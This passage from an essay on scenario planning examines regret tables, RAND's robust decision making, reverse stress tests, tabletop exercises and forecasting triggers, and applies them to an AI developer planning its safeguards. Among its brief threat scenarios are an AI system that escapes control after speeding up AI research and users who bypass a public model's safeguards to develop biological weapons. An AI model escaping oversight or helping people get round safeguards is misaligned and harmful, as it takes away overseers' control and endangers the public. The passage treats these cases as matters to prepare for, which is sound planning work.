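|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safeguards later | 90 (0) | 80 (0) | 10 (60) | 20 (25) | 60 |
| B: full safeguards now | 60 (30) | 65 (15) | 70 (0) | 40 (5) | 30 |
| C: base now, expand at a trigger | 80 (10) | 75 (5) | 55 (15) | 45 (0) | 15 |

A planner who trusts a forecast of steady progress picks Plan A, because it has the highest score in that column. This choice gains 5 points over Plan C if the forecast is right, but loses 45 if progress is fast. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against building on comfortable futures that merely seem probable, as a planner who chooses Plan A does. A planner using minimax regret would choose Plan C.

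The table also shows how unlikely fast progress would have to be to justify Plan A. If the two slower scenarios are equally likely, and so are the two fast ones, Plan A averages 7.5 points more than Plan C when progress is slow and 35 points less when it is fast. Plan A therefore scores higher on average only if the chance of fast progress is below 7.5 ÷ 42.5, or about 18%. Two directors who put that chance at 30% and 70% can still agree to reject Plan A.

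Plan C's advantage depends on the developer noticing the trigger and acting on it. If the developer misses it, the safeguards stay at their base level and Plan C's score in the fast scenario might drop from 55 to 15. Its regret there would then rise to 55, compared with 30 for Plan B, so Plan B would be the better choice. Plan C loses to Plan B once its score in the fast scenario falls below 40, and its average score there stays above 40 only if the chance of missing the trigger is below 37.5%. A developer that doubts it has at least a 62.5% chance of noticing the trigger and acting on it should therefore put the full safeguards in place now.

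A well-known objection to ranking plans by regret is that adding a plan nobody would choose can change the ranking. Suppose Plan D puts nearly all the company's money into safeguards and scores 95 in the fast scenario but only 20 in the others. Its largest regret is 70, so it isn't a serious option. But it raises the best score in the fast scenario from 70 to 95, so Plan C's regret there rises to 40 and Plan B's to 25. Plan B's largest regret is still 30, so it now beats Plan C, although neither plan has changed.

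Setting a minimum score avoids this problem. If the developer requires at least 40 in every scenario, Plan A fails in two of them and Plans B and C pass, whatever other plans are on the list. This requirement is close to the usual meaning of a robust plan, which is one that does acceptably well in every scenario. At a minimum of 50, all three plans fail, and the developer has to design a better one.

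Deciding what the numbers mean is harder. A score of 10 could stand for a bad financial year or for a stolen model used to attack a power grid, and scoring both on one scale implies that enough revenue could make up for either. Irreversible harms should therefore have their own minimum score, and high scores elsewhere shouldn't offset a failure to meet it. Specialists increasingly assess such goals separately. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the method he helped to develop as an analysis of several objectives as well as several scenarios.

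### Many simulated futures

Robust decision making is a method for testing plans that Robert Lempert, Steven Popper, Steven Bankes and others developed at RAND. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the steps. Analysts start with a plan, use a computer to run it through hundreds or thousands of futures, and search for the conditions that separate its successes from its failures. They then revise the plan to deal with those conditions, and repeat the process until the people responsible accept the result. Analysts more usually agree on a prediction first and then look for a plan that suits it, so people who disagree about the future may never get as far as discussing the plan.

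The main example is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California. In 2005 it planned to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but it hadn't considered climate change. Two years later, RAND began helping the agency test the plan in 200 simulated futures up to 2030, which differed in climate, the agency's success in carrying out the plan and other factors. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

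A statistical search then found that high costs occurred when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount of rain sinking into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. When only one or two of them happened, the plan did reasonably well. This finding is more useful than a general warning about climate risk because the agency can see what to watch and what to fix.

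RAND next tried a version with the same early investments, in which the agency compared projected supply and demand every five years and acted if the gap passed a set size. Failures fell from about 120 to about 30. The agency eventually chose this version and added some recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which reduced failures to 25. Doing everything on its list immediately would have prevented almost all failures but was harder to carry out.

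Most of the improvement therefore came from checking and adjusting, not from building more at the start, which supports the idea behind Plan C. But the simulated agency took every reading and always acted on it. A real one might postpone a review or argue about the result, so the figure of 30 has the same weakness as Plan C. The counts also aren't probabilities. Failing in 120 of 200 futures doesn't mean a plan has a 60% chance of failing, because the analysts chose which futures to include.

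In a second RAND case, the result depended heavily on one convenient assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a law under which the government backed insurance against terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay. Renewing the law saved money at almost any level of compensation above zero. Congress renewed it, and Lempert and colleagues say their analysis contributed significantly, though they are judging their own work.

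AI developers have no model of AI progress as good as a hydrologist's model of a river basin. The method can still help, because analysts use the model only to see which assumptions lead to which results. The AI Futures Project's simple model of coding uplift is enough for a small demonstration. The next table shows how many months after August 2026 uplift would reach 20, Kokotajlo's figure for an automated coder. The starting uplift of 1.5 and the doubling time of seven months are illustrative, and the other inputs come from the group.

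| Doubling time | Uplift of 2 today | Uplift of 1.5 today | Uplift of 1.04 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 15 | 19 | 32 |
| 5 months | 21 | 26 | 44 |
| 7 months | 30 | 37 | 62 |

If the developer had started a two-year security upgrade in August 2026, it would have finished too late in three of the nine cases (15, 19 and 21 months). As with the water plan, failure takes a combination of conditions. Fast doubling still leaves 32 months if the starting uplift is low, and a high starting uplift still leaves 30 months if doubling is slow. Instead of arguing about the arrival date, the developer can therefore measure how much AI speeds up its own engineers today, which it can do better than anyone else. It can also look for ways to shorten the upgrade, since an eighteen-month upgrade would finish too late only in the 15-month case.

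### Starting from failure

Simulations can only find failures among the futures analysts put into the model. A *reverse stress test* starts with the failure and works back to what could have caused it.

Bank supervision is the best-known example. In an ordinary stress test, the supervisor describes a severe recession and the bank calculates whether its capital would last. Passing shows that the bank could survive that particular recession. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommended that banks also work in reverse, by assuming they have failed and then asking what would have had to happen. Britain's financial regulator began requiring such tests soon afterwards.

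A hypothetical bank has £80 billion of deposits and £20 billion of cash and assets that it can sell within a day. In an ordinary test, the bank assumes that customers withdraw 10% of deposits, or £8 billion, and it passes easily. In the reverse test, it starts from the point where it runs out of money, which takes £20 billion of withdrawals. Ten companies hold £2.5 billion each, so eight of them could cause this. The bank then asks what would make eight companies leave in the same week. If they all work in one industry and share the same investors, a single rumour might be enough. The bank can limit the deposits it takes from any one industry without estimating how likely the rumour is. Silicon Valley Bank failed in a similar way in March 2023, when its customers, many of them technology companies with the same backers, withdrew $42 billion in a day.

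A developer might start with the sentence "In November 2027, a foreign government has a copy of our best model." Its staff then list ways this could have happened, such as an engineer taking a bribe, hackers getting in through a supplier's software, or somebody copying the weights during a rushed move to a new data centre. For each route, they ask what would have to be true beforehand. If two routes depend on someone among the 60 employees with full access to the weights, cutting that number to ten makes both harder.

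The developer can do the same for a plan. Plan C becomes worse than Plan B once its score in the fast scenario falls below 40, so the team asks what could push it that low. The test results might arrive late, or they might be ambiguous and the executives might argue about them for two months. The engineers who are supposed to expand the safeguards might all be busy with a product launch. These are ordinary problems, but a table of scores wouldn't show them, because whoever gave the plan a 55 assumed that the expansion would go smoothly.

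Reverse stress tests still depend on people's imagination, and a team can always list more causes of failure. Supervisors therefore want banks to focus on plausible routes to failure, which brings back some judgement about likelihood. The tests work best when several routes share a weak point that the organisation can fix cheaply.

### Exercises with people

A written test requires one person or team to guess how everybody else will behave, whereas in a *tabletop exercise* other people make those decisions. A facilitator describes a situation, and each player decides what their company, agency or government does. The facilitator then works out the consequences and starts the next round. According to *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on simulation software for policymakers, crisis managers still use these exercises as a main way to rehearse together and clarify who does what.

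Several games deal with AI. In Intelligence Rising, which researchers connected with the University of Cambridge helped to develop, teams play governments and companies racing to build advanced AI. The AI Futures Project runs a similar game, partly because players follow the interests of their roles. If a plan works only when a rival ignores an obvious opportunity, it will usually fail in the game because the person playing the rival takes the opportunity. One reader of the group's article objected that real leaders don't always pursue their country's interests, and may change policy because of an insult. This is a reasonable objection to a written scenario that assumes rational actors, but it applies less to a game, since players also get angry, bluff and misunderstand each other, though probably not in the same ways as a head of state.

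RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports the findings of 26 games on economic and social crises caused by advanced AI, run between April 2025 and May 2026. Most games lasted two hours and had ten to sixteen players, including former officials, business leaders and AI policy experts. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment schemes could respond. Players also found no good answer to competition with China, because faster AI adoption could worsen unrest at home and slower adoption could mean falling behind. RAND recommends, among other measures, emergency spending powers that lawmakers approve in advance and that take effect once job losses pass a threshold.

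The games are mainly evidence about preparation. If experienced officials repeatedly look for a policy tool and can't find one, it probably doesn't exist. The games aren't evidence that AI will displace workers at that speed, because RAND chose the crises and the players came from circles in which people already worry about them.

Governments and companies have also practised together. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held an exercise on an AI security incident with Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and others at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the agency kept the details of the incident secret, as organisers of such exercises normally do. Secrecy protects the participants but prevents outsiders from judging how well they did.

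A less demanding option is to work through an emergency on paper. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) does this for the US government with three cases: an AI system that escapes control after speeding up AI research, a foreign actor that steals a model's weights, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each case, Wasil and colleagues asked how the government would find out, what it could do, and what it lacked. In the first case, some of the developer's employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact, so the paper recommends regular interviews with staff at AI companies and a hotline with trained experts. Wasil and colleagues invented the employees' confusion, so it illustrates a possible gap but doesn't prove that one exists. They also recommend regular drills, which would be a better test because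 someone would have to call the hotline.

AI companies also run their own exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article published in October, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a large cyberattack that cut people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed that it runs "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios but said the scenarios were "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

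The report suggests that these companies take the possibility seriously, but it says little about how well they could handle a disaster itself. Their planning mainly concerns the political aftermath and focuses on educating members of Congress. The planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move quickly to shut down AI, but would be hindered by the economy's dependence on AI investment and by open-weight models, which nobody can recall. Curi writes that the executives know regulation has no chance of passing at the moment and want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. She doesn't describe any exercise in which a company practises halting a training run or withdrawing a model. OpenAI's exercises may include this, since its statement covers "a variety of circumstances", but a company that is well prepared for the politics could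 still be slow to switch off a dangerous model.

### The abilities a developer needs in many scenarios

An exercise prepares people for one event, and the real one will differ from it. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a virus that spread through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that governments should develop abilities instead of preparing responses to specific events. In *capability-based planning*, which defence and emergency planners already use, an organisation writes many different scenarios, lists the abilities each would require, and prioritises those that come up most often or have no substitute.

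The choice of scenarios can skew a plan. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency based its list of required abilities on 15 national scenarios, but 12 of these involved terrorism, so the list leaned towards terrorism too. To avoid this, Mengesha and colleagues use four types of AI crisis: loss of control, biological attacks, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. Within each type, they choose three yes/no questions, such as whether the harm is intended, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations of answers. They describe each ability as an action and a target, such as containing a model that is already in use.

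They then rate each ability in each scenario on whether it would apply, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether it is necessary or something else would do. They also score how effective it would be and how much it would harm third parties. A government can then apply whichever rule it prefers to these ratings. A no-regret rule counts the scenarios in which an ability helps without significant side effects, and a stricter rule counts only those in which it would decisively change the outcome.

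In a trial, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that result holds up, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk it accepts. Under the strict rule, however, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%. Coordination almost always helps but rarely ends a crisis by itself. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities were indispensable, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail.

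These numbers are only illustrative, as the paper itself stresses. The team rated just 13 of 65 abilities, nobody rated any of them more than twice, and the raters were the researchers themselves. The paper is also about governments, which have legal powers that companies lack. A developer can still borrow the method. With the four scenarios, part of its list might look like this:

| Ability | Stall | Steady | Fast | Fast, rival ahead |
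|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off any user or internal team within an hour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test a model for dangerous abilities within a week | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect weights from a well-funded foreign state | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check AI-run research that staff can't read in full | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Estimate what a rival's unreleased model can do | No | No | No | Yes |

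Protecting the weights matters less in the stall scenario because outsiders can download a similar model anyway. The developer needs to check AI-run research on a large scale only if AI takes over most of the research. It needs the first three abilities in most scenarios, so they are good candidates for Plan C's base, while the other two could wait for the expansion.

Counting scenarios isn't enough to settle this, though, because abilities take different amounts of time to build. If a reliable way of checking AI-run research takes two years to develop, a developer that waits until progress is clearly fast won't have it in time. That work has to start at the same time as the base, even though the developer wouldn't use the result in half of its scenarios. The ability to cut off access within an hour may take only a few weeks to set up, so delaying it gains very little.

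## Evidence on whether scenario planning improves decisions

Scenario planning takes weeks of senior people's time, and there is less evidence that it improves decisions than its reputation suggests. Much of that reputation comes from Shell. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) cites a US government report that estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed followed or adapted Shell's process. If accounts of Shell's success are partly exaggerated, many other organisations have copied the method on weaker grounds than they thought.

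### What Shell's planners presented

In the late 1960s Shell used a computer-driven system to plan six years ahead, on the assumption that the business would keep growing. In January 1971 its planners tried attaching probabilities to future oil costs. Jefferson (2022) writes in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* that the planners, in their paper, couldn't conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in 1974, says he had given the chairman of its British parent company a best guess of $10 to $12. By January 1974 the official price of Gulf oil was $11.65.

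Wack's team produced its first scenarios in 1971. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes four of them: business as usual, a tripling of the tax that producer governments took, weak economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. Each was internally consistent, but Shell's top managers couldn't base any decision on them.

The team then compared each oil exporter's reserves with its ability to spend more money usefully. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would start to fall within a few years. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than it could use. Wack's team found no country with both ample reserves and ample use for the revenue, so none had a strong reason to keep raising output as fast as its customers wanted. The planners concluded that producers would hold back supply and push up prices, whatever else happened.

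In September 1972, Shell's planners presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supply ran short around 1975, when the producing countries were due to renegotiate their tax agreement with the oil companies. The three A scenarios differed in whether private companies solved the problem, governments stepped in, or nobody solved it. The B scenarios assumed there would be enough oil, mainly to show managers how much had to go right for their existing plans to work.

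One B scenario needed what the team called three miracles. The first was that exploration would find enough oil in every region, though Shell's own staff put the chance at 30% in each. If there were only three regions and the finds were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3³, or under 3%. The second was that producers would pump as much as their customers wanted and put the surplus money in the bank, where inflation would erode it. The third was that a system with no spare capacity would never face a war, an accident or an unexpected peak in demand.

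Shell's top management responded by extending scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies, and deciding to warn the governments of oil-importing countries. Shell also asked its main refining and marketing companies to test their strategies against two of the A scenarios. But Wack estimates "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard.

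In 1973 the team dropped the B family and treated the disruption as certain, with only its timing and size unknown. It added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. Wack says this set finally got through to managers. He also says the events of October 1973, when Arab producers imposed an embargo, convinced the remaining doubters, so it is hard to separate the effect of the scenarios from that of the embargo.

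The planners correctly predicted the direction of the change and who would cause it, but they expected it about two years too late and underestimated the price. Jefferson reports that even the "Energy Crisis" scenario in the January 1973 planning book had oil rising to only $6.15, roughly half its price a year later.

### What Shell claimed and what historians dispute

Later accounts made larger claims for Shell's scenarios. A profile of Wack in strategy+business credits scenario planning with warning Shell's directors of the 1973 crisis, the larger price shock of 1979, the oil-price collapse of 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union. The management-training site Mind Tools also credits it with a substantial gain in Shell's fortunes and power. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) makes similar claims, and two of its three authors worked for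 the company. However, it also lists developments the scenarios missed or underrated, including China's rise, the backlash against globalisation and the new scale of terrorism.

A list of successes doesn't mean much without the number of attempts. Wilkinson and Kupers count 34 rounds of Shell scenarios and updates by 2013. Even at just two per round, that makes 68 scenarios. If each had a 5% chance of resembling some later shock by luck, Shell would expect three or four matches, and the chance of at least one would be 97%.

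Wilkinson spent nearly a decade on Shell's scenario team and Kupers was a senior executive there, so they had little reason to play down its record. They interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the operation and concluded that they had "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than other companies. Historians have found others who foresaw the oil crisis. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) mentions a BP study that foresaw that OPEC, the producers' cartel, would restrict supply. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) notes that other oil companies also warned governments about shortages. James Akins, an American diplomat, published a warning in spring 1973.

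The dates are also disputed. Wack places "the Rapids", his image of a canoeist approaching white water, in the 1973 scenarios, but Jefferson says Shell introduced it in October 1974, a year after the embargo. If Jefferson is right, one of the best-known symbols of Shell's foresight came after the embargo, although the A scenarios of 1972 preceded it.

The more important dispute is whether the scenarios changed anything Shell did. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, argues that the method won acceptance through the charisma of its practitioners and a growing industry of "thought leaders". Turnbull reports that Fosbrook doubts Wack's work affected Shell's operations, and replies that Wack's papers show it did influence the company. But Turnbull mostly traces influence on the British government. Shell used its crisis scenario to press for energy saving, partly to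 make importing countries look less dependent on oil and partly to weaken the case for nationalisation.

Andersson treats Shell's scenarios mainly as tools for shaping what managers, governments and the public expected of the oil industry. She also notes that economic historians paid by Shell wrote its corporate history, and argues that this helped turn the scenarios into a global brand.

Jefferson's memoir connects scenarios to two decisions at Shell. The early scenario work suggested that expensive oil would make coal and nuclear power more attractive, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which was developing a gas-cooled reactor. Shell gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices. Two years after the oil shock, Shell's chemicals business was considering a major expansion because demand seemed to be recovering.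 Jefferson says he used the medium-term scenarios to help persuade its planners that customers were only restocking. Scenarios therefore contributed to one costly purchase and may have helped prevent a mistaken expansion, though the evidence for the second is Jefferson's account of his own advice.

For a developer that wants to set triggers, the most relevant figure in the Shell case is Wack's one-third, the share of decision centres that the scenarios influenced. Most centres heard a largely correct warning a year before the embargo and carried on. Wack describes a long campaign to change managers' minds, but no agreed threshold at which Shell would stop ordering tankers or building refineries. A trigger might have helped, though Shell's experience can't show that it would have.

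### Experiments on judgement

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides who uses scenarios. They have mostly tested whether scenarios correct known errors in judgement.

One such error is overconfidence. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer, the ranges usually contain it much less than 90% of the time. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker asked management students for such ranges and found that working with scenarios generally widened them. For example, the heating-oil firm's sales director might expect to sell 28 to 32 million litres, then widen the range to 20 to 33 million after reading the story about the boiler ban.

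A wider range is an improvement only if it contains the true value more often and is still narrow enough to use. A range from zero to 100 million litres would almost always contain the true value, but the firm couldn't use it to decide how many tankers to order. Schoemaker explained the benefit as one bias offsetting another. In his account, people find detailed stories too convincing, and this reduces their overconfidence in the future they had expected.

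Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013) that people who had worked through a scenario exercise were less subject to framing bias and did better on the study's measure of decision quality. *Framing bias* is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic demonstration, 72% of people preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 lives to a gamble with the same expected result, but only 22% chose the programme when it was described as one in which 400 people would certainly die. Meissner and Wulf's experiment used a laboratory case with no later outcome, so it couldn't show whether the participants' decisions would have turned out well.

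Framing matters to developers too. "The model refused 98% of dangerous requests" sounds much better than "the model helped with 2,000 of 100,000 dangerous requests". A scenario exercise might make executives less sensitive to the wording. Setting a numerical trigger before the test deals with the problem more directly, because executives have already decided how to respond if the model helps with 2% of dangerous requests.

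These two studies are about how people think, and neither tested whether scenario planning helps anyone notice a warning sign sooner or act on it. Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether scenario planning counters biases such as tunnel vision. Wilkinson and Kupers give an example of the method introducing a bias. When Shell's planners presented three scenarios, managers tended to pick the middle one as their best guess, so from 1989 the planners usually presented two.

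### When the probabilities add up to more than one

More seriously, Tetlock's research suggests that working through scenarios can make people's probability estimates less coherent. He asked experts to judge the probabilities of political futures, such as whether Canada would break up, and then to work through more detailed scenarios for each (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). The detailed scenarios all came to seem more likely, and the experts' probabilities added up to well over one, even though the outcomes were mutually exclusive. Open-minded experts, who were normally the better forecasters, were particularly prone to this. Experts with one firm theory of the world found it easier to dismiss stories that didn't fit.

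Suppose a developer's strategy team thinks there is a 20% chance that its main rival will publish the weights of its best model next year, and an 80% chance that it won't. The team then considers particular ways each outcome could happen.

| The rival publishes | Chance | The rival doesn't publish | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win customers | 10% | Fear of misuse | 35% |
| Under pressure from its government | 8% | To protect its revenue | 40% |
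| After a leak makes secrecy pointless | 9% | A court or regulator stops it | 20% |
| For some other reason | 8% | | |
| **Total** | **35%** | **Total** | **95%** |

The two totals add up to 130%. Each story reminded the team of a real possibility, but the team didn't lower its estimates for the others enough. Dividing both totals by 1.3 makes them add up to 100% and gives a 27% chance that the rival publishes. This correction doesn't show whether 27% is more accurate than the original 20%, which may have been too low because nobody had thought about a leak.

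Tetlock's finding matters for triggers. If the developer had agreed to speed up its defensive work once the estimated chance of publication passed 30%, the workshop alone would have set off the trigger, because it raised the estimate from 20% to 35% without any news about the rival. A company that uses a judged probability as a trigger should therefore make the estimates for all outcomes add up to 100% and ask for them the same way each time. A countable trigger, such as the number of the rival's models whose weights are already public, is usually safer.

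### Studies of firms

Researchers have also compared companies that use scenarios or similar methods with companies that don't. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies by René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz, which found that formal foresight work helped firms notice, interpret and respond to change, influence others and learn. But such a survey depends heavily on companies' opinions of their own efforts, and people who have spent years building a foresight department are unlikely to say it didn't help.

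Some studies have looked at business results instead. In *Does Scenario Planning Affect Performance?*, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) examined British water companies and small IT consultancies. They found some links between scenario planning and performance, but no consistent pattern, and called the work exploratory. The two industries are also very different. A water company has a regional monopoly and regulated prices, so even an excellent scenario exercise may have little effect on its profits.

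*Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) assessed how well companies' foresight practices matched their needs in 2008, then compared the companies' results in 2015. The well-prepared firms were 33% more profitable than the average and had 200% higher growth in market value. Measuring foresight first is a strength of the study, because profits in 2015 can't have funded the practices assessed in 2008.

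Firms still chose whether to invest in foresight, which creates a selection problem. Firms that were already well run in 2008 may have been more likely to have both a good foresight team and good results seven years later. The study also measured foresight in general, which includes scanning for new technologies and passing on what staff hear from customers. Even if foresight caused the whole difference, nobody could tell how much of it came from scenarios.

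Survivorship can distort such results even when firms start out identical. Suppose 50 of 100 such firms use scenarios and make bolder bets as a result. Half of the users double in value and half go bankrupt, while the non-users' value stays the same. The two groups are still worth the same in total, but a researcher who studies only the firms that still exist seven years later will find that the average scenario user is worth twice as much as the average non-user.

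The Shell example is subject to selection bias. Business schools teach it because the oil shock happened, and a company that wrote equally careful scenarios about a shock that never happened would probably not appear in a textbook.

Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette (2023) examined existing reviews of the field in *Types of Scenario Planning and Their Effectiveness*. They found that writers use "scenario planning" for quite different procedures, and that evidence of its effectiveness is limited. The results are hard to combine because a two-hour workshop and a year of interviews and modelling may both count as scenario planning, and a poor result for one is little evidence about the other. None of these firm-level studies isolates the effect of setting a trigger in advance.

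### Scored forecasts and unscored scenarios

Forecasters such as Tetlock think the lack of good evidence is partly the planners' fault. If planners gave probabilities, others could score their accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes/no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

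People forecasting AI haven't always done much better than chance. Convergence Analysis gives a Brier score of 0.207 for yes/no questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus, and cites an analysis which found that the site's forecasts only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress. These results are poor and rather old, but they at least measure how accurate the forecasts were. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for 50 years of corporate scenarios.

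Scenario planners reply that scoring scenarios for accuracy misses their purpose. When colleagues congratulated Shell's team on getting 1973 right, one member answered that they were "personal trainers", not forecasters. Wilkinson and Kupers argue that scenarios make leaders more comfortable with an open future and bring hidden assumptions into the discussion, neither of which a Brier score measures. Quantification can also hide assumptions. Shell built a detailed world energy model for its 2007 scenarios, but within a few years it had failed to fit the financial crisis, the American shale-gas boom and Germany's faster move to renewables. The January 1971 paper is an even better example for the planners, because its probabilities covered only a range of prices that actual prices soon moved outside.

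Planners rightly argue that a scenario can be useful without coming true, but they can't also use successful predictions as proof that the method works. Cornelius and colleagues come close to doing both. They say Shell's record of anticipating major changes made scenarios more credible inside the company, then call accuracy "only of secondary importance". The argument that accuracy is secondary is also weaker once a company attaches a trigger to a scenario. A company that plans to halt a training run at a certain reading needs to know whether that reading distinguishes one future from another.

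Convergence Analysis proposes combining scenario planning with forecasting, using scenarios to identify the questions forecasters should answer. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a fuller version in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). In their version, planners write several scenarios and identify early signs that each is coming true. They turn these signs into questions with deadlines, and forecasters give probabilities and are scored on their accuracy. The scenarios themselves don't need to be scored, and forecasters don't have to decide on their own which questions matter.

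Suppose a developer starts with a 30% chance of fast progress. As a signpost it can measure itself, it chooses whether, by 30 June 2027, its engineers will complete a fixed set of tasks at least four times as fast with AI as without it. Forecasters put the chance of this speedup at 70% if progress is fast and 20% if it isn't, so the overall chance is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 35%. Seeing the speedup by that date would raise the chance of fast progress to 0.21 ÷ 0.35, or 60%, and not seeing it would lower the chance to 0.09 ÷ 0.65, or about 14%.

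The answer could change the developer's decision, because a "no" would lower the chance of fast progress to below 18%, where Plan A (safeguards later) has a higher average score than Plan C. Plan A would still miss the minimum score of 40 in both fast scenarios. If forecasters had instead given the signpost a 50% chance in both futures, either answer would leave the chance of fast progress at 30%, and there would be no point in watching the signpost.

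Neither proposal comes with a trial showing that it improves companies' decisions. The weakest part is the pair of conditional estimates. The developer can score the 35% in July 2027, but it can never directly check both the 70% and the 20%, because only one future happens. It would need answers to many similar questions to learn whether its forecasters are accurate, and if progress is fast, it may have only one or two before it has to decide.

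## Turning scenarios into triggers

After choosing a signpost, a developer must decide which reading should change its plans. Planners have two established methods for this. Assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army, starts from the beliefs a plan depends on. Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which came from Dutch water management, starts from the conditions in which a measure stops working. With either method, the trigger has to come early enough to leave time for a response. If a capability doubles at a steady rate, a developer can work out how early with one line of arithmetic, but the answer depends heavily on the doubling time.

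### Starting from a plan's assumptions

In the late 1980s the US Army was planning up to 30 years ahead, mostly by extrapolating trends. RAND suggested examining the plan itself. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as a claim about the future that underlies an organisation's current plans. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change those plans significantly without it.

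Planners list the important assumptions and pick out those that a plausible event could overturn. For each one, they choose signposts to watch. They also define *shaping actions*, which make the assumption less likely to fail, and *hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation in case it does. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar explains the difference with a dinner date. Taking an unreliable car to the garage beforehand is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action.

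Dewar and his co-authors looked for the weak assumptions in the Army's plan by asking 16 experts to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. Each expert could ask ten yes/no questions about the world before guessing what the Army now did. One question was whether any country had a military force that could threaten the United States. The questions showed which changes would matter without requiring anyone to predict them. A developer could try the same exercise with its security and safety staff, asking them to imagine waking up in 2030.

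A signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake, which is much easier to achieve for some assumptions than for others. The Army assumed that its long-range weapons would stay effective. It could watch for other countries demonstrating countermeasures, and the usual gap between demonstrating a technology and fielding it gave a rough timetable. The Army also assumed that it would keep a leading role in maintaining global stability, but at a workshop run by its training command, nobody could name a single event that would clearly show this was no longer true.

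Dewar and colleagues use "signpost" for both the thing watched and the reading that matters. Their example from Shell shows why it helps to separate the two. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic and worried that better relations with the Soviet Union would bring cheap Soviet gas into Europe. Its planners identified possible reforming leaders to watch for, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Dewar and colleagues presume that Shell followed its plan when Gorbachev appeared, but their source, Peter Schwartz, gave no details of what it did. The account includes what Shell watched for, but no agreed reading at which it would cancel the platform.

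The most useful part of the method for a developer is its test of whether an action can wait. The planner asks how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning there would be, and how long the action would take. If the action would take less time than the warning allows, the organisation can wait for the warning. Without a warning, it can still wait if it could act fast enough after the assumption fails. Otherwise it should consider acting now.

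If a developer expects six months' warning, for example, it needs to start a two-year security upgrade before the warning comes, but it can wait for the warning before working on a system for cutting off a team's access, which takes a few weeks to set up.

There is little evidence of how well this works. Dewar and colleagues wrote that nothing done in the short term could prove the value of a planning method, and they judged theirs by whether planners found it useful. Dewar later described a manufacturing company whose plans relied on continued economic growth. His team pointed out this assumption in late 2000, but the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn.

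### Planning for the point where a measure stops working

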